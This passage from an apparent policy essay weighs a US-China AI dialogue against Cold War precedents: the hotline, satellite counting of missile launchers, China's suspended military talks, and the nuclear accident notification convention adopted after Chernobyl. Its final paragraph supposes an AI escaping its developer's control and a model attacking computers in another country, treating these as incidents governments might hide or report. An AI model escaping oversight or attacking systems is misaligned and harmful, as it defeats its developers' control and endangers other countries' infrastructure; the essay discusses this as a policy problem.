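But the hotline did little to cause those agreements. The arms race continued while the line was open, and the Soviet Union added about 1,500 land-based long-range missile launchers between 1963 and 1972. The missile agreements became possible because each side could count the other's launchers by satellite and neither was far behind. There is no working method of counting for AI, and the American president says his country's lead is a reason to share nothing. More meetings would not produce a counting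 method or change the president's position, although engineers from both countries could start developing one.

A modest channel can still be useful if it works in a crisis. The superpowers kept the hotline open through the invasion of Afghanistan and the missile dispute of 1983, and agreed in 1984 to add a fax link. China has suspended such contacts during disputes. It cancelled talks between military commanders in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. It declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023 after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, and it suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over weapons sales to Taiwan. Putting the AI dialogue under the trade talks adds another risk, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

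Governments may also be slow to report their own accidents. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days, until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Five months later, countries adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. An AI that escapes its developer's control releases no radiation for other countries to detect, and reporting the escape would reveal to the rival what the model could do. Both sides are therefore most likely to report incidents that the other would soon notice anyway, such as a model attacking computers in the other's country. A definition limited to such incidents would be narrow, but each government could check whether the other was keeping to it.
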